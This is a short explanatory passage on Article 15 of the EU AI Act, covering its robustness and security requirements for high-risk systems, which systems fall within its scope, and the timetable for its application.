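The European Union's AI Act treats the two problems separately. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup and fail-safe plans. Its fifth covers outsiders' attempts to change how the system behaves, and includes adversarial examples among the attacks to address. Showing that a system works on data from new hospitals, or that it resists attacks, is therefore not enough on its own to satisfy the article.

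The article applies to only some of the systems described here. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if it needs outside certification as a medical device. Separate vehicle-approval law covers cars. Under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, which excludes most malware detectors.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply to makers of medical devices.
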